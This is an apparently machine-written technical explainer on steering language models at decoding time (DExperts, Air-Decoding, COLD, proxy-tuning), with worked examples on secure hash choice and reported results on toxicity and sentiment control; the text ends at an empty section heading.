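# Steering language models at decoding time with experts, anti-experts and energy functions, and its use against insecure code

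## How a language model chooses each token, and where decoding-time control acts

Decoding-time control steers a language model's text as the model generates it, without changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). The property the user wants to control is called the attribute, and it might be the sentiment of a review, the absence of insults in a chat, or the security of a piece of code. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) starts from the scores of the model being steered, called the base model, then adds the scores of an expert trained on wanted text and subtracts those of an anti-expert trained on unwanted text. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) rebalances similar scores so that strong control does not ruin the text's fluency. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) samples a whole passage at once using an energy function, which gives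 low values to texts that satisfy the constraints. The main experiments for all three methods used English prose, so their use against insecure code needs separate evidence.

### From logits to a token

A language model works on tokens: whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, taken from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

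$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution, the token joins the text, and the computation starts again. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditioned on the tokens before it.

Suppose a model with a five-token vocabulary has to continue the Python fragment `hashlib.`, which calls a library of hash functions. MD5 is an old hash function with known breaks, while SHA-256 is a sound choice. The logits below are invented.

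| Token | Logit | Softmax probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `md5` | 4 | 0.636 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| `sha256` | 3 | 0.234 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| `sha1` | 2 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.090 |
| `new` | 1 | 0.032 | 0 | 0 |
| `blake2b` | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so here it always writes `md5`. Pure sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities in the softmax column. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those. Nucleus sampling (top-p) instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. `md5` and `sha256` together reach 0.870, so the set also includes `sha1` if p is above 0.870. Temperature divides all logits by a number t before the softmax. At t = 0.5, the probability of `md5` rises from 0.636 to 0.865.

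Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all five changes nothing. Adding 2 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by $e^2$, about 7.4. For example, raising the logit of `sha256` from 3 to 5 increases its probability from 0.234 to 0.693 and lowers that of `md5` to 0.255. Methods that steer through next-token scores differ mainly in how they calculate what to add to each logit.

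Truncating the list of candidate tokens is meant to keep sampled text coherent. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large. Greedy decoding ended in a repetition loop in 73.66% of cases, against 0.28% for human text. Pure sampling hardly ever looped, but it drifted into incoherence. They attributed this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together probable enough to be sampled regularly. A fixed k keeps too many tokens in some contexts and too few in others, because the number of reasonable continuations ranges from one or two to hundreds. The nucleus grows and shrinks with the context. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason for truncation by proving that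 discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of the language.

Truncation also limits steering. Liu and colleagues keep only the base model's top-k or nucleus tokens before they adjust any logits, so that strong steering cannot promote nonsensical tokens with low base-model probability. In the table, however, `blake2b` is a good hash function that falls outside the nucleus, so under this ordering no increase to its logit can bring it back.

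### Controlled generation and how researchers score it

Ordinary generation samples a text X with probability P(X). In controlled generation the aim is to sample from P(X | C), where C is a control condition, and Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write it as the same token-by-token product with C added to what each token depends on:

$$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$$

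Their survey separates hard control, which demands particular words, lengths or formats, from soft control over abstract properties such as sentiment or safety. Requiring a program to call a certain function would be hard control, while requiring it to be secure is closer to soft control. In both cases, the text must meet the condition and still be good, and experiments usually report three numbers.

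Attribute success is the share of outputs that have the wanted attribute, generally as judged by a classifier. Zhong and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on Yelp reviews, and it labeled 98.53% of its test set correctly. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. They recorded each prompt's highest score and how often at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher. Classifier errors make these measurements less accurate. Liu and colleagues note that such detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities, so they added human ratings.

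Perplexity stands in for fluency. A reference model reads the finished text and assigns a probability to each of its N tokens, and

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw among 20 equally likely tokens. Papers on control treat lower perplexity as better, which is only roughly right. In the GPT-2 Large experiment, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, greedy output 1.50 and pure sampling 22.73. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that a good decoder should produce text with a perplexity close to that of human text, not below it. The mean can also mislead, because a few degenerate outputs with very high perplexity can raise it sharply even when a method's typical output is fine.

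Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 measure diversity as the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens, for n = 1, 2 or 3) divided by the length of the text. The five-word text "the key is the key" contains three distinct words, so its Dist-1 is 3/5 = 0.6. These measures detect when a model gets a good classifier score by repeating one phrase.

These figures are safe to compare within one table, but comparisons across tables or papers are doubtful. Liu and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2 XL, while Zhong and colleagues used the smaller GPT-2 Large. For DExperts on sentiment, Liu and colleagues report a Dist-1 between 0.56 and 0.60, while Zhong and colleagues report 0.16 in their own set-up. For code, perplexity does not measure whether the program runs, so the security experiments use unit tests and vulnerability checks instead.

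### Five places where control can act

The most direct place to steer a model is in its weights. Continued pretraining (often called DAPT, for domain-adaptive pretraining) keeps training the base model on text that has the wanted attribute. In their comparison, Liu and colleagues used the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 63 million tokens. CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, was trained on texts that each open with a control code, such as a marker for reviews followed by a star rating, and the user supplies the code at generation time. Neither approach slows generation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that each new attribute requires more data and another compute-intensive round of training, which can also damage the model's general fluency. Liu and colleagues add that this kind of training can steer only towards wanted text, not away from unwanted text. That criticism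 is fair for DAPT and CTRL but less so for reinforcement learning, where a reward model can give an unwanted output a low score.

A learned prefix leaves the weights alone. In prefix-tuning, a short sequence of trainable vectors stands before the prompt, where the model can attend to it as it would to ordinary context. Training proceeds as usual, on text with the wanted attribute, except that the gradient updates only the prefix. Zhong and colleagues write the loss as

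$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log P_{\lambda,\theta}(x_k \mid x_{<k}, H_\theta)$$

with $\lambda$ for the frozen weights of GPT-2, $H_\theta$ for the prefix and $\theta$ for its trainable numbers. Unlike a written prompt, the vectors need not correspond to any words. *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025) puts the trainable share at about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Used alone, a plain prefix is a weak control: in the sentiment test by Zhong and colleagues it reached 62.15% accuracy. DisCup, a method that brings a classifier into the training of such prompts, reached 95.20% there, though on a larger GPT-2, so the weakness seems to lie in the training objective more than in the prefix as a place to intervene.

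A model's hidden states are the internal vectors that each layer passes to the next, between the input and the logits. A steering method can add a fixed vector to them or compute a correction during generation. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) computes a correction at each step, using the gradient of an attribute classifier to shift the hidden states in the direction that makes the attribute more likely. This slows generation. On one GPU, Liu and colleagues measured 25.39 seconds for a PPLM continuation of at most 20 tokens, compared with 0.094 seconds for GPT-2 without steering.

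Altering next-token scores takes the least computation, since the base model has already produced them. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) trains a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, and reweights each candidate token by that prediction. GeDi (generative discriminator) makes its prediction by applying Bayes' rule to language models conditioned on the attribute. DExperts and Air-Decoding also alter next-token scores. This kind of control needs little access to the base model. For example, Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through a commercial interface that returned only the 100 highest log probabilities at each step.

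Standard decoding cannot revise a token once it has chosen it. This is a problem when the right word depends on what comes after it, as in Qin and colleagues' example, "The ___ has eight legs". COLD therefore acts on the whole output sequence and keeps every position adjustable until the end. Sequence-level control is interesting for code because, in many security flaws, an early line is harmless or dangerous depending on a later one. However, COLD requires much more access to the base model because it computes gradients through it, which an interface that returns only text or scores does not allow.

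The literature classifies these methods differently. Liang and colleagues group PPLM with FUDGE under decoding-time intervention. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also puts both methods in one category, "guided decoding", and places DExperts under "contrastive decoding". Those labels are based on the source of the steering signal or the moment of intervention. If methods are sorted by what they change, PPLM belongs with those that change hidden states.

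### What "without retraining" means

PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts, Air-Decoding and COLD all leave the base model's weights unchanged. However, PPLM and FUDGE need a trained classifier, and GeDi needs a trained language model. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) describes decoding-time intervention as working "without training models". Similar phrases are common, but taken literally they are wrong for most of the methods above.

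DExperts leaves the base model unchanged but requires fine-tuning two other models, an expert and an anti-expert, for each attribute. Training took longer with more data. With GPT-2 Large on a single GPU, the non-toxic expert took 14 hours and 35 minutes on 1.4 million comments, the toxic anti-expert took 1 hour and 37 minutes on 160,000, and each of the two sentiment models took a little over three minutes on fewer than 5,000 film reviews. The auxiliary models may be much smaller than the base model, which saves training compute. However, they have to run at every step of generation, which makes it slower. A 20-token continuation took 0.186 seconds with small experts and 0.334 seconds with large ones, or two to three and a half times as long as GPT-2 alone.

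In the two-attribute case, Air-Decoding trains two prefixes, one for the wanted attribute and one for its opposite. Zhong and colleagues attach each prefix to a frozen GPT-2, so each "auxiliary model" is GPT-2 with a few extra vectors in front. These take less compute to train and less space to store than the auxiliary models in DExperts, but both methods still need labelled examples. Applying either method to code security requires first collecting code with the flaw and code without it.

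COLD is the only one of the three that trains no model. Qin and colleagues used GPT-2 XL unmodified and expressed each task as a weighted sum of constraint functions. They did tune the weights on a development set, which is a modest form of fitting. Their energy functions also include a second language model that reads from right to left, which other researchers had already trained on a web corpus and released. For a programming language, a user would have to find or train a comparable model, or leave that term out.

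## DExperts: adding an expert's scores and subtracting an anti-expert's

At every generation step, DExperts runs the base model, the expert and the anti-expert on the same text so far and combines their logits. Liu and colleagues presented the method at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2021. Their base models were GPT-2 Large and the small GPT-3 Ada, so the results below don't show how the method performs on current systems. Later methods use the same formula to steer much larger models with the difference between two small models' logits.

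### The formula and its derivation

Write $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert. DExperts draws the next token from

$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the control strength. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives back the base model, and a negative $\alpha$ swaps the roles of expert and anti-expert.

The same rule has a second form in terms of probabilities. By the definition of softmax, $P(v) = e^{z_v}/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $e^{z_u}$ over the vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives $z_v = \ln P(v) + \ln S$, and $\ln S$ is the same for every token. The expert's and anti-expert's logits can be rewritten in the same way, so that

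$$z_v + \alpha\,(z_v^+ - z_v^-) = \ln P(v) + \alpha \ln \frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)} + c$$

where $c$ collects the three constants. Like any constant added to every logit, $c$ drops out of the softmax, and what remains is

$$\tilde{P}(v) = \frac{P(v)\,\big(P^+(v)/P^-(v)\big)^{\alpha}}{\sum_u P(u)\,\big(P^+(u)/P^-(u)\big)^{\alpha}}$$

DExperts multiplies each token's base probability by a ratio that is above 1 if the token is more likely in wanted text than in unwanted text. It then rescales the probabilities at each step to sum to 1 (local normalisation), which differs from reweighting whole texts.

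Liu and colleagues call this a product of experts, after a technique that Geoffrey Hinton published in 2002. Several models each assign a token a probability, and the combined probability is proportional to the product. One value close to zero is enough to rule out a token, whereas if the probabilities were averaged, a high value from another model could keep it likely. The anti-expert's probability is a divisor, so a high value counts against the token. More experts or anti-experts could be included by adding or subtracting their logits, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

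This version of the `hashlib.` example has a three-token vocabulary, an expert trained on secure code and an anti-expert trained on insecure code. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `md5` | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.093 | 0.010 |
| `sha256` | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.778 | 0.891 |
| `blake2b` | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.130 | 0.099 |

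At α = 1 the weights are 0.5 × 0.286 = 0.143 for `md5`, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for `sha256` and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for `blake2b`. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.543, gives the probabilities in the table. At α = 2 the ratios are squared, so the weights become 0.041, 3.6 and 0.4, with a sum of 4.041. Each unit of α multiplies the odds of `sha256` against `md5` by 3/0.286, or 10.5, so the odds rise from 0.8 under the base model to 8.4 at α = 1 and 88 at α = 2.

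The probability of `blake2b` rises to 0.130 and then falls to 0.099, even though the expert gives it twice the probability that the anti-expert does. It falls because `sha256` has a higher ratio of expert to anti-expert probability and takes a growing share. As α increases further, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely that token was under the base model. Very strong control therefore discards the base model's information about which continuations are fluent.

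At many steps, the expert and the anti-expert should assign almost equal probabilities to the plausible tokens, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a common word. The ratio of their probabilities is then close to 1 for those tokens, and the base model's distribution barely changes.

### Why truncation has to come first

Ratios are least trustworthy when both probabilities are tiny. Suppose the example had a fourth token, `Tuesday`, to which the base model and the expert each give a probability of one in a million ($10^{-6}$) and the anti-expert gives one in ten billion ($10^{-10}$). All three models make the token practically impossible after `hashlib.`, yet the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is 10,000. That difference is noise, since neither the expert nor the anti-expert was trained on anything like it.

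At α = 1 this does little harm, because the weight of `Tuesday` is $10^{-6} \times 10^4 = 0.01$, which gives a probability of about 0.6%. At α = 2 its weight is $10^{-6} \times 10^8 = 100$, while the three sensible tokens have a combined weight of 4.04, so the system would write `hashlib.Tuesday` about 96% of the time.

This is why Liu and colleagues truncate the base model's distribution first. If $V'$ is the set of tokens in the base model's top-k list or nucleus, the truncated logits are

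$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v & \text{if } v \in V' \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and $z'$ replaces $z$ in the formula. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, no finite addition can bring an excluded token back. In the example, a nucleus with p = 0.95 keeps the three hash functions and removes `Tuesday`. Truncating after the combination would fail, because by then `Tuesday` is the most probable token and any top-k list or nucleus would include it. Once the logits are combined, DExperts samples from the result without further truncation.

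### Detoxifying GPT-2

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to stop GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) from producing toxic text. The expert and the anti-expert were copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Medium (355 million) or Large, fine-tuned on comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that also makes Perspective API. Several people had labelled each comment. The researchers trained the anti-expert on comments that at least half of these annotators had marked toxic and the expert on comments that none had. They left out the rest.

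The prompts were 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, which has about 100,000 from web text. The test therefore looked at whether models produce offensive text without provocation. Each method generated 25 continuations per prompt, of at most 20 tokens each, using nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. DExperts used α = 2. PPLM was so slow that it was run on only 1,000 prompts. "Probability of toxicity" in the table is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity.

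| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | Dist-3 | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 | not reported |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 | 0.276 |
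| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

With large experts, the probability of toxicity fell by about three quarters, from 0.520 to 0.128, while perplexity rose from 25.45 to 32.41 and diversity hardly changed. This probability is based on the worst of 25 continuations, so it is much higher than the rate for a single continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk, 0.520 would mean about one toxic continuation in 35, and 0.128 about one in 180.

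Small experts reduced toxicity slightly more than large ones but had higher perplexity (38.20). Medium experts look like the best compromise in the table, since they match the large ones on fluency and take 28% less time. Two small experts together have about a third of the base model's parameters but still double the generation time, probably because time per token does not shrink in proportion to model size.

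GeDi also compares wanted with unwanted text, but it converts the comparison into a class probability. For a single step with equal priors, that probability is $P^+/(P^+ + P^-)$, which cannot exceed 1. A token whose ratio $P^+/P^-$ is 100 gets 0.990 and one whose ratio is 1,000 gets 0.999, so GeDi barely separates them, whereas DExperts at α = 1 boosts the second ten times as much as the first. Liu and colleagues take their results as evidence that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than estimating a class from them. The comparison is not entirely even, because they chose the two methods' settings differently. They ran GeDi at its developers' recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeated words that may account for part of its perplexity of 60.03, but chose α = 2 for DExperts after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

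When used alone to generate text, the non-toxic expert still had a toxicity probability of 0.464, and its perplexity was higher than that of DExperts at any size. Most of the benefit evidently comes from the contrast with the anti-expert.

### How much the toxicity scores can bear

All the toxicity figures above depend on one automatic classifier. Liu and colleagues warn of its bias on text about minorities and of a mismatch between toxicity as a concept and what a classifier measures, so they added human ratings. They compared DExperts (with large experts) with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 of the prompts. Each comparison used two pairs of continuations per prompt, for 960 pairs in all. Three crowd workers judged each pair, choosing which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, with ties allowed.

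In each comparison, the raters judged DExperts less toxic more often than the alternative. They chose it as less toxic 10% more often than they chose unsteered GPT-2, and rated the two equally fluent. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.520 and 0.128, but two random continuations of a harmless prompt are usually both inoffensive, so comparing a pair reveals a difference less often than checking the worst of 25. The human ratings support the finding that DExperts reduces toxicity, but they are weak evidence of how much.

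A more pointed objection is that the evaluation was circular. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the classifier. They describe a loop in which researchers label training data with Perspective scores and then use Perspective to grade the models trained on those labels, and they cite DExperts as an example. This seems to be wrong about the experts, whose training labels came from human annotators. DAPT was the only method in the table whose training data Liu and colleagues selected with Perspective, and it did far worse than DExperts even though the overlap should have helped it. A weaker objection still applies, because Hartmann and colleagues note that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's own training data. The experts and the classifier could therefore share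 blind spots.

The classifier also changed over time, and it had no version numbers that would let researchers call an older model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the continuations that Liu and colleagues had published. The absolute scores shifted, but after rescaling, most methods kept almost the same relative positions. Of those in the table, only DAPT moved noticeably, towards lower toxicity. The lead of DExperts over GPT-2, PPLM and GeDi therefore looks more reliable than the figure of 0.128, which belongs to one version of the classifier. Rescoring the prompt collection cut the number of toxic prompts from 21,744 to 11,676, but only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic. This hardly affects the DExperts test, which used non-toxic prompts.

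Some of the 0.128 toxicity that remains after steering may be classifier error. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM and several kinds of filtering, though not DExperts, on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. On average, human and automatic scores rose and fell together across the methods, but after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high automatic scores that remained. Welbl and colleagues also found that 20 tokens can be too little context for a judgement, and that cutting a text off mid-word can leave a fragment that looks like an insult.

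Their study also found that detoxified models became worse at predicting ordinary text, with the largest decline on text by and about marginalised groups. Fluency and diversity scores would not show this decline, and Liu and colleagues did not measure it for DExperts.

The original measurement will be impossible to repeat after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Human raters or other classifiers will still be able to score the published continuations.

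### Limited access and limited data

DExperts can steer a model whose logits are hidden, because log probabilities differ from logits only by a constant and work equally well. Liu and colleagues adjusted the 100 log probabilities that OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-3 Ada and sampled from those tokens, which amounts to top-k truncation with k = 100. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.515 to 0.111 and average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293, about the same as with GPT-2. The experts were fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, so experts do not have to be built from the model they steer. They must share its vocabulary, though, because the formula adds and subtracts scores token by token.

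To find out how much training data the method needs, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on five amounts of text, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens. The smallest amount is about 650 comments, or 0.4% of the toxic data, and takes around three minutes of training on one GPU. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, training on this amount lowered the average maximum toxicity to roughly the level of GeDi, and more data gave better results.

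The figure of "650 toxic comments" slightly understates the training data, since the expert also trained on an equal number of tokens of non-toxic comments. The result is still encouraging for attributes with few labelled examples. However, it concerns overt insults, which a model can recognise from individual words. An attribute that depends on how distant parts of a text fit together could need far more examples.

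### Steering sentiment in both directions

For sentiment control, Liu and colleagues used one model trained on positive film reviews and another trained on negative ones. The same pair steered text in both directions, with α = 3.2 for positive text and α = −3.2 for negative text. To test whether the control worked on other subjects, they took prompts of 4 to 10 tokens from general web text and had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times. They kept 5,000 neutral prompts (12 or 13 positive continuations), 2,500 negative prompts (none) and 2,500 positive prompts (24 or 25). In the adversarial test, they steered against the tone of the prompt.

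The table gives the percentage of continuations that a sentiment classifier labelled positive. Good control means high numbers in the first two columns and low numbers in the next two.

| Method | Towards positive, neutral prompts | Towards positive, negative prompts | Towards negative, neutral prompts | Towards negative, positive prompts | Perplexity, towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
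| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.02 | 0.00 | 50.02 | 99.08 | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 52.68 | 8.72 | 39.05 | 89.74 | 142.11 |
| CTRL | 61.81 | 18.88 | 37.63 | 79.05 | 43.79 |
| DAPT | 77.24 | 14.17 | 33.28 | 87.43 | 30.52 |
| GeDi | 86.01 | 26.80 | 8.73 | 39.57 | 58.41 |
| Matching expert alone | 79.83 | 43.80 | 24.32 | 61.67 | 64.32 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.72 | 4.43 | 34.05 | 93.75 | 46.00 |
| DExperts, small experts | 94.57 | 31.64 | 3.85 | 45.25 | 42.08 |
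| DExperts, large experts | 94.46 | 36.42 | 3.77 | 35.99 | 45.83 |

DExperts controlled sentiment well on neutral prompts but much less reliably on adversarial prompts, whose sentiment was the opposite of the target. On neutral prompts, it made 94.46% of continuations positive when steering toward positive sentiment, and all but 3.77% negative when steering toward negative sentiment. On adversarial prompts, only 36.42% of continuations came out positive after a negative prompt, while about 64% came out negative after a positive prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that a positive opening is easier to turn negative than a negative one is to turn positive.

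Training and evaluation partly overlap here too. Liu and colleagues report that the classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts, which may favour DExperts over GeDi and CTRL, whose training reviews came from elsewhere. When they retrained GeDi on the same reviews, its control became one or two percentage points worse.

Human raters again checked the results independently, comparing 1,200 pairs of outputs. They rated DExperts better at turning a positive prompt negative than GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62–78% of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment but was much less fluent and topical. For turning a negative prompt positive, DExperts beat every baseline on sentiment, fluency and topicality.

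Liu and colleagues also varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. Fluency fell smoothly as control over sentiment increased. They chose 3.2 because, above that value, control improved less for each increase in perplexity. They plotted a similar curve for toxicity, with α from 1.0 to 2.2. Neither range extends far beyond the chosen setting, so these results do not rule out the attribute collapse that Zhong and colleagues later described at high control strength.

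A last experiment, only a proof of concept, used DExperts to change the sentiment of existing sentences. The base model, BART, read a sentence and reproduced it, while the sentiment experts received only the new sentence as it was generated. With α = −3.5, a remark that oat milk is tasty and good for the environment became a claim that it is toxic and bad for the environment. With α = 2, a sentence about good food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which has the requested tone but drops the complaint. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a risk of similar reversal in detoxification, where the same pair of models can be used to generate hateful text.

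### Why the two experts should come from the same domain

In the sentiment table, the positive expert used alone did better on negative prompts than DExperts (43.80% against 36.42%), but its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 64.32. The expert had been trained on film reviews, and its continuations read like film reviews whatever the prompt. In her talk on the method, the lead author, Liu, showed continuations of "Trust in automation can only evolve from". The positive expert continued with the emotions at the heart of a story and the freshness of its premise. DExperts, using that same expert, wrote about experience, research and insights for businesses.

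Subtraction is what removes the films. As a simplification, suppose that an expert's logits are the sum of a part $d$ for the domain, such as film vocabulary and the style of reviews, and a part $a$ for the attribute. Then

$$z^+ - z^- = (d + a^+) - (d + a^-) = a^+ - a^-$$

and the domain cancels out. If the expert came from another domain, the difference would contain a domain term as well, and α would amplify it together with the sentiment. This is why Liu and colleagues trained their non-toxic expert on online comments. They did not expect it to be free of bias, but it had to resemble the toxic anti-expert in everything except toxicity.

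The variant without an expert breaks this symmetry. It uses the base model in the expert's place, so that $z^+ = z$ and the formula becomes

$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha z^-\big)$$

or, in terms of probabilities, $P\,(P/P^-)^\alpha$ before normalisation. In the `hashlib.` example at α = 2, this leaves `md5` with a probability of 0.130, compared with 0.010 when the expert takes part. The difference $z - z^-$ now includes everything that distinguishes general web text from film reviews, so part of the steering is simply away from talk about films.

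With only a negative anti-expert, 60.72% of continuations on neutral prompts were positive, up from 50.02% without steering. On negative prompts, 4.43% were positive. The text was no more fluent than with full DExperts, as perplexity was almost the same (46.00 against 45.83). Liu and colleagues conclude that steering away from negative sentiment gives too little guidance towards positive sentiment.

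The ratio $P/P^-$ may explain why negative prompts were the worst case. After a gloomy opening, GPT-2 and the anti-expert both give high probability to gloomy words. Where their distributions agree, the ratio is close to 1 and increasing α changes little. A positive expert is needed to supply probabilities that differ from both.

For toxicity the anti-expert alone worked much better, with a probability of toxicity of 0.191 against 0.217 for GeDi, although perplexity rose to 52.02 and Dist-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73. This is probably because the prompts and most of GPT-2's continuations were harmless, so the base model was already a fair substitute for a non-toxic expert. The variant also needs no labelled examples of non-toxic text. It is therefore a reasonable choice when the base model usually gets the attribute right, but a poor one when the base model's most likely continuation is the one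 to avoid.

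## Steering large models with the difference between two small ones

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes far more hardware than running it, and outsiders cannot change weights that a model's owner keeps private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, proposed tuning a small model instead and transferring the effect to the large one. Proxy-tuning reuses the DExperts formula, which the same lead author had introduced three years earlier. The base model is a large untuned model, the expert is a small tuned one, and the anti-expert is the same small model before tuning. The method doesn't require collecting unwanted text, and both small models may already be available to download.

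### What proxy-tuning assumes

Let $z$ be the large model's logits and $z^{*}$ the logits it would have after fine-tuning. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains the method with an identity:

$$z^{*} = z + (z^{*} - z)$$

The bracket is the effect of tuning on the large model, which is unknown unless someone tunes it. Proxy-tuning puts the effect on the small model in its place:

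$$\tilde{P} = \text{softmax}\big(z + (z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

This is DExperts with α = 1. The substitution is exact if tuning changes the difference between any two tokens' logits by the same amount in both models. That is plausible for habits that models of any size pick up, such as answering a question instead of continuing it, but doubtful for skills that only the large model can acquire.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, using the 7-billion-parameter version and its tuned variants to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter version. The tuned models are Llama 2 Chat in the first five rows and Code Llama Python in the last two. "Gap closed" is the gain from proxy-tuning divided by the gain from direct tuning.

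| Test | 7B tuned, alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| Toxic continuations, % (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Misleading questions, free answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
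| Arithmetic word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| Python functions (CodexEval) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| Data-science code (DS-1000) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap across the first five tests. It transferred style and refusals almost completely but closed only half of the arithmetic gap. For the smaller, 13-billion-parameter model, it closed 77% of the arithmetic gap, so the approximation got worse as the size ratio grew. On misleading questions with free-form answers, the proxy-tuned model did better than the directly tuned one because it was more truthful. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the weights can damage knowledge the model already had.

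Code gave the weakest results. Across two model sizes and two benchmarks, the proxy-tuned model beat the small code model alone in only one of four cases, as measured by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the unit tests. The formula can be regrouped as $z^+ + (z - z^-)$, the small code model plus the difference between a large and a small general model. Liu and colleagues suspect that more general pretraining adds little once a model has been tuned for a domain. Any proxy-tuned system for secure code therefore needs a comparison with the small secure model alone, as well as with the unsteered large one.

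Proxy-tuning steers the base model's full distribution, whereas DExperts truncates it first. Keeping the full distribution helped when Liu and colleagues used an expert trained to put four hash marks before the final answer of an arithmetic problem. The marks were originally very unlikely tokens, so truncation could have removed them, but more than 99.7% of the steered outputs followed the format. In the instruction-following tests, steering changed the most probable token at only 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, mostly near the start. Steering only the first few tokens still worked poorly, because the untuned model soon went back to repeating itself endlessly.

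### Where the approximation fails

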